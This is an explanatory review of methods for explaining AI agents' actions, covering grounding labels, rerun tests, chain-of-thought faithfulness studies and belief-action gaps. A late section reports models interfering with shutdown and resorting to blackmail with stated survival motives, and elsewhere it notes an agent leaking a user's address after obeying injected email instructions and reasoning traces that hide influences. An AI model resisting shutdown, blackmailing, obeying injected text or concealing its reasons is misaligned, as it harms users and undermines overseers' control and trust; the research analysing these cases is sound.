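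The three marks have eight possible combinations, and the code gives each its own label:

| Treated as settled? | Agent's own evidence? | Environment's evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
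| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |

Vineis and colleagues regard "ungrounded" and the three "missed" labels as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. A language-model version of the robot that ordered beer again after a delivery might be labelled "missed external evidence", because it acted as if a question were undecided after a message had answered it.

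The labels, actions and observations make up a structured report. A language model is then instructed to turn this report into prose, using no other information.

### Treating "Ann is out" as settled

Suppose the user in the coffee task asks for coffee from Ann's office if she is in, and the agent never checks. This invented log shows what it does instead:

```
Step 1   check belongings    ->  own staff card, some money
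Step 2   take own card       ->  card taken
Step 3   walk to kitchen     ->  arrived
Step 4   use machine         ->  coffee
```

The request gives two requirements, establishing whether Ann is in and getting the coffee. A third, having a staff card available, comes up during the run. Vineis and colleagues' method allows for such additions, although their experiments fixed all the requirements at the start. After step 1, the labels would be as follows:

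| Requirement | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Establish whether Ann is in | Ungrounded | The agent takes a card, which it needs only for the kitchen, but has no evidence about Ann |
| Have a staff card available | Externally grounded | The check of its belongings found one |
| Get the coffee | Genuine gap | The agent has no coffee yet and does not act as if it had |

An explanation faithful to the log would be: "The agent took its card and got coffee from the kitchen. It did not check whether Ann was in." The user can see from this what went wrong, even though the agent got the coffee.

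The label changes to "self grounded" if the agent writes "Ann is out, so I'll need a card" before taking one, because this sentence is a reflection and counts as the agent's own evidence. Vineis and colleagues don't class that label as a mismatch. The agent knows no more about Ann than before, but it has removed the warning by stating its assumption. For facts that an agent can only learn by looking, an investigator should treat "self grounded" as a warning too.

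The label also depends on how the requirement is worded. Suppose the agent checks the office, finds Ann there and takes its card anyway. If the requirement is to establish whether Ann is in, the tool result satisfies it and the label is "externally grounded", even though the agent ignored the result. If the requirement is that Ann is out, the label is "ungrounded", the same as if the agent had never checked, because the labels record only whether there is evidence for a requirement and not whether there is evidence against it.

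### How well the reports match the logs

Vineis and colleagues tested their method on 548 logs of agents answering questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. They ran two agents on 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and on 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The other 116 logs were of GAIA runs and came from a public collection called TRAIL.

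For comparison, they asked the same language model to fill in the structured report with a single prompt. An annotator also wrote reports by hand from 32 of the original logs. A generated report's score was the share of the annotator's entries it matched, and an entry with any error counted as a miss. The full method scored 0.816 on average, against 0.061 for the single prompt.

This shows that a model needs help to produce an accurate report of this kind, although strict scoring widens the gap. The study also used only a small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and a stronger one might do better from a single prompt.

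The score also depended on the log. It was 0.904 for one of their own agents and 0.842 for the other, but only 0.644 for the TRAIL logs, which mostly contain the agent's internal reasoning and don't show explicit calls to external tools.

The annotator also rated the overall quality of the prose explanations, giving a positive rating to 97% of those from the full method and 31% of those that a model wrote directly from the raw log. The annotator judged every explanation from the full method to be at least partly faithful to the log.

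In another condition, the model wrote prose explanations from reports it had filled in using a single prompt. The annotator found 90% of these explanations faithful to their reports, but only 48% sufficiently complete. A faithful explanation can still be poor if the report it is based on is poor.

Vineis and colleagues then tried to replace the annotator with another language model. This judge greatly overrated overall quality, approving 83% of one group of 23 explanations written from raw logs, whereas the annotator approved 22%. It was more useful for checking faithfulness when it could compare each explanation with the full method's structured report. It flagged 14 of the 16 explanations the annotator considered unfaithful to the log. But it also rejected about 20 of the 70 the annotator had accepted, so it works better as a filter for human review than as a final check.

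In all of these runs, the agent answered questions with fairly clear requirements. A goal such as planning a holiday or repairing a large program may be much harder to divide up.

### Finding where a run went wrong

Logs can also help diagnose failures. Chaduvula and colleagues gave a language model the log of each run, without the outcome, and asked it to flag six kinds of problem, including losing sight of the user's aim, choosing an unsuitable tool and failing to keep track of the current state. An agent has lost track of the state when its plan or memory no longer matches the world, for instance because it relies on an outdated constraint.

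On 50 airline customer-service tasks, the judge flagged poor state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The paper reports 28 successes, but these percentages fit 31. Either way, the link is strong enough to suggest where an investigator should look first.

Other flags were less helpful. The judge flagged incorrect tool calls in 45% of successful airline runs but only 32% of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that many of these errors were minor and that the agents recovered from them. An explanation that blames a failure on the first visible error could therefore be wrong.

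They also studied 33 tasks that involved finding information on the web. The judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither of the two successes. This is weak evidence, because two runs picked at random would both have lacked the flag nearly 30% of the time.

Chaduvula and colleagues accept that their results are correlations. A difficult task could cause both poor state tracking and failure. They recommend storing each explanation with the log entries that support it and the results of any checks, such as replaying the run. This is sensible even for a short task, because anyone who doubts the explanation can check the evidence.

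### Inferring a belief from the action it should explain

The structured report can support a claim about what the agent had seen, because the observation is in the log. Its claims about what the agent treated as settled are weaker. In the coffee log, the only sign that the agent assumed Ann was out is that it took a card. But the log and the label would be the same if the agent had lost track of the part of the request about her office, or if it had picked the kitchen because that option came first in the prompt.

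Using the label to explain the action is circular. In "The agent took its card because it believed Ann was out", the evidence for the belief is the action itself. The same sentence could explain a BDI agent's action, because a BDI agent's belief is in the log before the agent acts. The pointer rule doesn't prevent the circularity, since the pointer leads to a real entry, the taking of the card.

So the method can make an explanation log-faithful if "treated as settled" describes only how the agent behaved. In *From Models to Systems*, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of tool-using systems should also show how the record of a run causally influences behaviour. For the coffee agent, that would mean changing the prompt's information about Ann and rerunning the agent to see whether it still takes the card.

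## Testing whether a stated reason produced the action

Before the coffee agent took its card, it read the result "Ann: out". To find out whether that result affected its choice, someone has to change the result and run the agent again. The same test also works on BDI agents and is simpler there.

### Rerunning a BDI agent

An investigator restores the beliefs and goals the agent had when it chose a plan, changes the belief the explanation cites, and runs the interpreter for one cycle. If that plan no longer applies or the interpreter selects a different one, the belief affected the choice. Debrief tested the simulated pilot's memory in much the same way.

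When asked why it took its own card, Winikoff's agent cites three beliefs. If the investigator deletes the agent's belief that it has its own card, the agent borrows a colleague's, so that belief mattered. If the investigator deletes the belief that any staff card is available, the kitchen plan no longer applies and the agent goes to the shop. The belief that Ann is absent is slightly harder to test, because a program may represent it by storing nothing about her. In that case, the investigator has to add the belief that she is in. The office plan then applies, and whether the agent selects it depends on how it ranks Ann's coffee.

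If the selection rule doesn't involve chance, one rerun per belief is enough. But the investigator must be able to run the interpreter without the agent acting. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) calls this a "dry-run" and proposes it for explaining why an agent would not do something in future. Developers would probably have to modify the agent to support dry-runs.

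### Rerunning a language-model agent

The language-model agent has no stored belief about Ann to delete, but its prompt contains the result of checking her office. The investigator changes "Ann: out" to "Ann: in" in the log, removes everything after it, and lets the agent continue with simulated tools. The tools have to match the change, so that Ann is still in if the agent checks again. Because the software samples the model's output, the agent may act differently each time, so the investigator runs it many times from both the changed log and the original log cut at the same point.

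Removing the later text is important because the model may otherwise follow the agent's old sentence "Ann is out" instead of the new result. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured this effect with an agent that archives unlocked files and must leave locked ones alone. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and later received a notice that its lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B, a small model, acted without new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of these cases with its old notes still in the prompt and in 10 without them.

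Suppose the investigator runs the coffee agent 50 times with each result and gets these invented numbers:

| Result of checking the office | Runs | Trips to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: out | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| Ann: in | 50 | 45 (90%) |

The difference is 6 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for it is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. This gives about −4 to 16 points. The interval includes zero, so the runs don't support the claim that the agent went to the kitchen because Ann was out.

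They don't rule out a small effect either. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points would take about 280 runs with each result. But even a difference of 16 points would make Ann's absence a minor reason, since the agent nearly always uses the kitchen when she is in.

If the agent had gone to the kitchen in only 12 of the 50 runs with Ann in, the difference would be 72 percentage points, with an interval of about 59 to 85, which would support the stated reason. The explanation would still be weaker than a BDI agent's, because the investigator couldn't say what the agent would have done on that particular occasion if Ann had been in, only that it is much more likely to use the kitchen when she is out.

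*Position* (2026) describes the same test in general form. An investigator takes the factors described as decisive in a reasoning trace, changes them in a new prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies.

### Four criteria for a stated reason

A reason can pass the rerun test and still be a poor explanation, so it helps to check four criteria separately:

| Criterion | How "I used the kitchen because Ann was out" could fail | How to check |
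|---|---|---|
| The reason was present | The agent never checked Ann's office | Read the log |
| It made a difference | The agent would have used the kitchen anyway | Change the fact and rerun |
| Nothing important was omitted | The agent also favoured the kitchen because it came first in the prompt | Change other possible influences and rerun |
| It came before the choice | The model had settled on the kitchen before it considered Ann | Cut the reasoning short at different points |

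A BDI agent's beliefs are normally present before the choice, though some may make no difference to it. Omissions are rare if the interpreter makes the whole decision, because the explanation function goes through the conditions the interpreter tested. With a language-model agent, an investigator has to check all four criteria. Researchers often call a good result on any one of them "faithfulness", so a reader has to look at what each test measured.

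### Planted hints

To find omissions, researchers plant an influence. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning trace, usually called a chain of thought (CoT), mentions the hint.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but none of the traces mentioned it. Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), the traces mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used it.

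How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test with only harmful hints would have made its traces look almost complete.

Agents get much of their information from tools, and their traces seem to omit the influence of tool results more often than that of user messages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added clues to the user's own views, placing identical text either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among answers that matched the user's views, fewer traces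 stated a decision to tailor the answer when the clues were in a tool result. This was true of all 15 models, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points.

The largest gap exaggerates the practical problem, because the model with that gap seldom followed clues from tools. Among all runs with a clue, the share of answers that followed it without stating a decision to do so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four.

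Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm side when given no clue. They also say that their measure doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the answer. It does show that a tool result's absence from a trace is poor evidence that the result had no influence.

### Altered reasoning

Other tests keep the facts fixed and change the reasoning text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the text short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered text probably wasn't needed.

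That doesn't make the trace false, because a capable model may be able to produce the answer without writing out any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this possibility about Lanham and colleagues' results. In the family of models they tested, the 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger models did.

Cutting a trace short also gives evidence about when the model settled on an action. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer once the model was 70–85% of the way through its trace. Okcu and colleagues found that their agents' preferences for an action settled well before the trace ended. Reasons that first appear near the end are therefore the most doubtful as causes of the action.

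*Project Ariadne* reversed the logic of an agent's first reasoning step, let the agent write the rest, and compared the new answer with the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. The paper concludes that much of the reasoning did not produce the answers. That conclusion is too strong, because the agent often corrected the contradiction in a later step, which is a way of using its reasoning. The evidence is also limited. The paper describes 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another, and all came from an agent built on one older model, GPT-4o.

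Mouseli and Moayedi's file task is a better test, since an agent can't work out from general knowledge which files are locked. They wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. They let the model reason about each history, then swapped the reasoning between them. When the file was locked and the agent kept its own reasoning, it never moved the file. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. These counts are nearly the same as the 45 and 41 when the file really was unlocked.

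So in this task, the agent acted on the reasoning even when the history contradicted it. In a harder version, where the lock had changed once since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are small and come from the same developer.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tried changing only the sentences in the agent's reasoning that described the lock. This altered the agent's move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the unchanged conclusion and plan rather than the stated fact. An investigator testing the coffee agent could easily make the mistake of changing "Ann is out" to "Ann is in" but leaving "so I'll use my own card in the kitchen". If the agent still went to the kitchen, the investigator would learn little about whether Ann's absence mattered.

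Actions depend more reliably on the text that precedes them when ordinary code reads that text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) compared models that wrote an intermediate result and then worked out the answer themselves with models that passed the result to a tool. Across eight models and four datasets, using the tool almost eliminated mismatches between the result and the answer. A BDI interpreter has the same advantage because it always uses the beliefs it reads.

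### Omitted hints and necessary reasoning

Hint tests have led some researchers to reject reasoning traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used such traces treated them as explanations, and it challenges this practice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace may omit the hint and still contain reasoning that led to the answer.

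They began by reproducing the discouraging result. They gave models hints such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, or black squares marking an option. When one of their smaller models switched to the hinted answer, its trace failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then measured two ways in which the hint could have worked. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the trace written without the hint, *c*ₕ the trace written with it, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

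direct effect = p(*x*ₕ, *c*) − p(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = p(*x*, *c*ₕ) − p(*x*, *c*).

For the direct effect, the model sees the hint but has the reasoning trace it wrote without the hint. For the indirect effect, the model has the trace it wrote with the hint but no longer sees the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect clearly differed from zero for all three smaller models on every set of questions, so part of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning text even though the traces did not mention the professor.

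The language model used to detect mentions found only 31% of them. Two of the other tests gave the same findings when limited to traces with no hint words, so the missed mentions probably don't undermine the main argument. One model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, but that is little help to a user who sees only one trace.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how an unmentioned hint influences a model's reasoning. They took 40 traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They gave the model longer and longer portions of each trace, with the hint removed, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. Someone reading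 one of these traces would see steps that contributed to the answer, but not the hint that had biased them.

Whether a trace is useful also depends on whether the model needed to write it. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems that they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others took some work, such as finding the length of a line of text and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of those runs in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

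METR also gave another model the problem and the trace, without the clue. This model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. Detection was about as good for clues that needed no written reasoning, although the traces often failed to mention those clues. The models date from 2025, and METR used an unnatural prompt to make them rely on the clues. The result still makes sense, because a model that has to write out its reasoning can't easily leave all of it out.

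This supports some stated reasons more than others. If an agent compares the prices and delivery times of 20 suppliers, its written comparison probably contributed to its choice. The coffee agent could pick the kitchen without writing anything, so we need to rerun it to test whether its sentence about Ann contributed.

### Tracing an action to a sentence

It would be expensive to rerun an agent for every line of a long log. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, narrow the search by using the probabilities that the model assigns to text. They divide the log into items, such as messages, tool results and thoughts, and reveal them to the model one at a time. After each item, they calculate the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took. If *a* is that action and *C*₁ to *C*ᵢ are the items so far, then

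ψᵢ = log p(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

The gain *g*ᵢ is large if the action becomes much more likely when item *i* appears. With invented probabilities, the coffee agent's log might look like this:

| Latest item | Probability of taking its own card | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.10 | |
| "Ann: out" | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| The check of its belongings | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| The sentence about Ann and the shop | 0.97 | 0.26 |

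Qian and colleagues then score each sentence in the items with high gains. They measure how much the action's log-probability drops when they remove the sentence, and how high it stays when the sentence is the only text. The final score is the sum of the two.

They tried this on eight runs of agents built on Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring item was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, an agent leaked a user's address after reading an email that contained malicious instructions, and those instructions scored highest.

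To check the scores, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed, and kept those all five chose. The method's top sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, and at least one of its top three always was. Removing each sentence in turn, without the second measurement, scored 81.25% for the top sentence and 93.75% for the top three. The two top-sentence results equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the methods' top choices may differ in only a couple of cases.

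The more serious limitation is that the annotators judged causes by reading the text. Their agreement shows that the method finds plausible reasons, but not that those reasons are faithful. The gains also depend on the order of the log, and a sentence such as "I'll use my own card" can have a large gain just because it announces the action.

Qian and colleagues' method is therefore best for choosing which lines to test by rerunning the agent. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs that kind of test, but only on failed runs. It replaces one step, re-executes everything after it, and looks for replacements that turn the failure into a success.

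### A case of apparent self-preservation

Reruns can also test a motive that people attribute to an agent. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were solving maths problems when a message warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The interference looked like self-preservation, but the models also had instructions to finish the problems, which a shutdown would prevent.

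Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning traces. When it failed to comply despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. The team then varied the instructions, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
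| Instruction that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last version is the most informative because it removes the conflict between the two instructions without further emphasising the shutdown. If Gemini had mainly been trying to survive, finishing the maths problems should not have made it comply. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every run of the last three versions.

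These results support the reason given in the traces, at least in this environment. They don't rule out a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction overrides. The two motives can also overlap, since an agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to keep running until it does. In 89% of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the first version, the trace included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge, so Gemini may not have taken the threat seriously.

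The effect of clearer instructions also depends on their wording and position. Palisade's own versions reduced resistance but did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

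Macar and colleagues tested whether self-preservation led to the action in another scenario, in which models resort to blackmail. Some traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and let the model continue, repeating this until the idea stopped coming back. This took only about one to four attempts, and the outcomes hardly changed. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

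This is good evidence that the sentences about survival didn't drive the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the situation in the prompt stayed the same and could have influenced the model even without those sentences. To test the motive, someone would have to change the situation, as the Google DeepMind team did.

### Chance, edits and backup reasons

A single rerun shows very little. In the version of the coffee test that supports the stated reason, the agent still goes to the kitchen in 24% of runs with Ann in, so someone who reran it once would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing another kitchen trip and wrongly dismissing the reason. Conversely, an investigator who tests 20 irrelevant reasons, each with a 95% interval, should expect about one to look important by chance.

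Chaduvula and colleagues suggest replaying runs with fixed random seeds and tools. This helps reproduce a run, but the investigator still has to repeat runs once the prompt has changed. Fifty continuations of one log show only how the agent behaves from that point in that log. For a claim about coffee errands in general, the investigator would need many different errands. They should then treat each errand as one unit when calculating the intervals, because runs of the same errand tend to resemble one another.

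An edit can give misleading results if it changes more than the fact being tested. For example, the Google DeepMind team's clearer instruction also told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, because Gemini sometimes stopped without requesting one. That addition may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%. A control edit that rewords the fact without changing it can help detect this problem. If changing "Ann: out" to "Ann: not in her office" affects how often the agent goes to the kitchen, the test is partly measuring the effect of wording.

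An edit can also be too unnatural to work. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

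Backup reasons can hide a real cause even in a BDI agent. The coffee agent used its own card to make coffee in the kitchen. If an investigator deletes its belief that it has a card, the agent borrows one and still goes to the kitchen, so the belief was not necessary for the trip. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) addresses this problem in formal models of argument. Its definition of a cause allows an investigator to change several suspected causes together and to hold other facts as they actually were. The agent did not actually borrow a card, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed, deleting the belief does prevent the agent from making coffee in the kitchen.

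The language-model agent might have a backup reason too. Perhaps it avoids the office when Ann is out because it can't get in, and when she is in because it doesn't want to bother her. The investigator can test this by adding a note that Ann welcomes visitors to her machine. The invented table below gives the number of kitchen trips in 50 runs:

| | No note | Note welcoming visitors |
|---|---|---|
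| Ann: out | 48 | 47 |
| Ann: in | 45 | 11 |

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they keep the agent out of the kitchen in most runs. Either Ann's absence or the agent's reluctance to bother her was enough to send it there. The original rerun test changed only one of these, so it gave no evidence for a reason that did matter.

The difficulty is knowing which reasons to combine. A BDI agent's plans list the conditions that could matter, but for a language-model agent the investigator has to think of them. Even 20 possible reasons make 190 pairs.

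## Measuring whether the agent acts on its beliefs and goals

We might explain an agent's trip to the kitchen by saying that it wanted coffee and believed Ann was out. This explanation holds only if an agent with that goal and belief would go to the kitchen. A BDI interpreter guarantees that it would, because the interpreter selects plans by checking them against the agent's beliefs and goals. A language model, however, might correctly represent that Ann is out, prefer the kitchen to the shop, and still walk to the shop.

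Rerunning the agent with one fact changed tests one reason at a time. Researchers have also tried to measure how well a model's actions follow from its beliefs and values as a whole. They estimate what the model believes and values, work out which action should follow, and compare that action with the one it took.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues made this comparison for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a maze drawn with text characters. The maze is a 9-by-9 grid, and the agent can enter 39 of the cells. It has to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal cell, moving one cell at a time. Before each move, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, but none of its earlier moves. The model writes a reasoning trace and then chooses left, right, up or down. The main data are 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

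Probes estimated the agent's beliefs. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a fact from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One probe predicted the agent's position, another whether it had the key, and a third whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the maze.

To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the preferences that would make those choices likely. The method assigns a value to each state and assumes that the agent tends to choose moves that lead to higher-valued states.

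Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and let E be the average over the states the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent took action *a*\*, its expected regret is

Δ = E[ maxₐ V(s, a) ] − E[ V(s, a\*) ].

This splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I, where

R = maxₐ E[ V(s, a) ] − E[ V(s, a\*) ]

I = E[ maxₐ V(s, a) ] − maxₐ E[ V(s, a) ].

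R, the belief-action gap, is how much worse the action was than the best available one, judged by the agent's belief. I, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing. Only R counts against explaining the action by the agent's beliefs and goals.

Suppose the coffee agent thinks there is a 30% chance that Ann is in, and its options have these invented values:

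| Action | Ann in (30%) | Ann out (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the office | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Go to the kitchen | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Go to the shop | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent goes to the shop, but the kitchen is the best choice given its belief, so R = 5 − 4 = 1. If the agent knew where Ann was, it could go to the office when she was in and the kitchen when she was out, which would be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. So I = 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, and the expected regret is R + I = 2.5.

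Winikoff's BDI agent has a gap of zero because the interpreter always takes the option it ranks highest among those it believes are available. Its value of information is also zero because it is certain that Ann is out. Both values would still be zero if Ann had returned to her office without the agent knowing, because they are calculated from the agent's beliefs.

### Before and after reasoning

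Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities twice for each decision, once using the move the model chose when made to choose straight from the prompt, and once using the move it chose after reasoning.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
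| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by 43%, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probes identified the agent's exact cell in 34.8% of states outside their training data before reasoning, and in 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

The size of this effect may be overstated, because a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the decoded position covers many cells, the expected value of each move is an average over many starting points, and such averages tend to be closer together. Expected regret is less affected by this, and it fell only from 0.700 to 0.670 in the unseen states.

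The inferred values also predicted the agent's moves poorly, getting 45.2% of held-out moves right after reasoning and 29.2% before, when random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the later values fit better. The activations don't seem to be the cause of the poor predictions, because in a separate four-room maze the same method predicted 96.0% of moves when trained and tested on optimal moves, but only 45.4% of the agent's own. The agent may not have followed any consistent ranking of states, in which case an explanation that cites its preferences has little to describe.

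In three of its mistakes, the agent tried to walk into a wall, yet when Okcu and colleagues asked the model separately, it correctly answered that there was a wall in that direction. These cases show that a foolish move is poor evidence of a false belief, even though most people would assume the agent had not noticed the wall. They don't prove that it knew about the wall when it moved, because the question may have made the model check something it had overlooked.

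### When the agent settled on a move

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's choice developed during its reasoning, across 1,276 decisions in 95 runs. They cut each reasoning trace at up to 80 points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. They defined commitment as the point after which the most likely move never changed.

The median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace. Before commitment, the leading move changed six times on average. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the choice was stated in words in the trace. In all but one of these, the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier.

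A reason that first appears after commitment cannot have changed which move was ahead, though it could still have helped keep that move ahead. Even when the model gave the move it eventually chose a probability above 0.9, another move later took the lead 9% of the time.

Changes in belief accounted for few of the changes in preference. At each point in a smaller set of traces, the researchers asked the model whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The leading move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. However, all six facts were visible in the prompt, and the model may have been changing its view of which route was shorter, which none of the questions covered. The result mainly rules out that the agent kept changing its move because it kept misreading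 its surroundings.

### Transplanted text and edited activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested what controlled the choice. They took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the added reasoning had led to, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made from the prompt. This happened even when they added only the first tenth of the reasoning.

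Inserting a single sentence that told the model to double-check and then named its second choice as the correct move could also change its choice. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

The transplants show that the reasoning text affects what the model does, but not why. The transplanted reasoning often describes a different position in the maze, so the model may have adopted a false belief about where it was and then acted sensibly on it. Or it may have gone in the direction the reasoning argued for without using the description of the position.

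Editing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues worked on the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where another probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. When they pushed the activations towards a particular move, the model chose it in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

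They note that other edits might work better and that the model may still use the information. But an explainer has no good grounds for reporting a decoded belief as the cause of an action until editing that belief changes the action.

### The gap in other tasks

A toy maze and one small model are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for a similar gap in three kinds of game with hidden information, including a form of poker. They tested gpt-oss-20b and two larger open models. The games have points, so the researchers did not have to infer the models' values.

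In four of five comparisons, probes gave better estimates of the hidden information than the models did when asked. Acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have earned more points in about 95% of games. But Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to predict the truth, so a "belief" here means the most accurate estimate a simple probe can extract. Some of the gap may come from information the model never used. In at least one kind of game, the prompt told the model to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning.

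Another approach needs no access to activations, so it also works on closed models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models information about patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked for a diagnosis. If the reported probability is the belief behind the diagnosis, it should reflect all the information the model used to judge whether the patient was ill. If a model reports 40% for every patient in a group but diagnoses the disease mostly in those who have it, it must be using information that it left out of the probability.

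All 16 combinations of model and medical task showed some sign of this. Knowing the model's diagnosis as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with wide margins of uncertainty. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models were more likely to diagnose the disease as their reported probabilities rose, and found that they clearly were in nine of the combinations and clearly were not in one.

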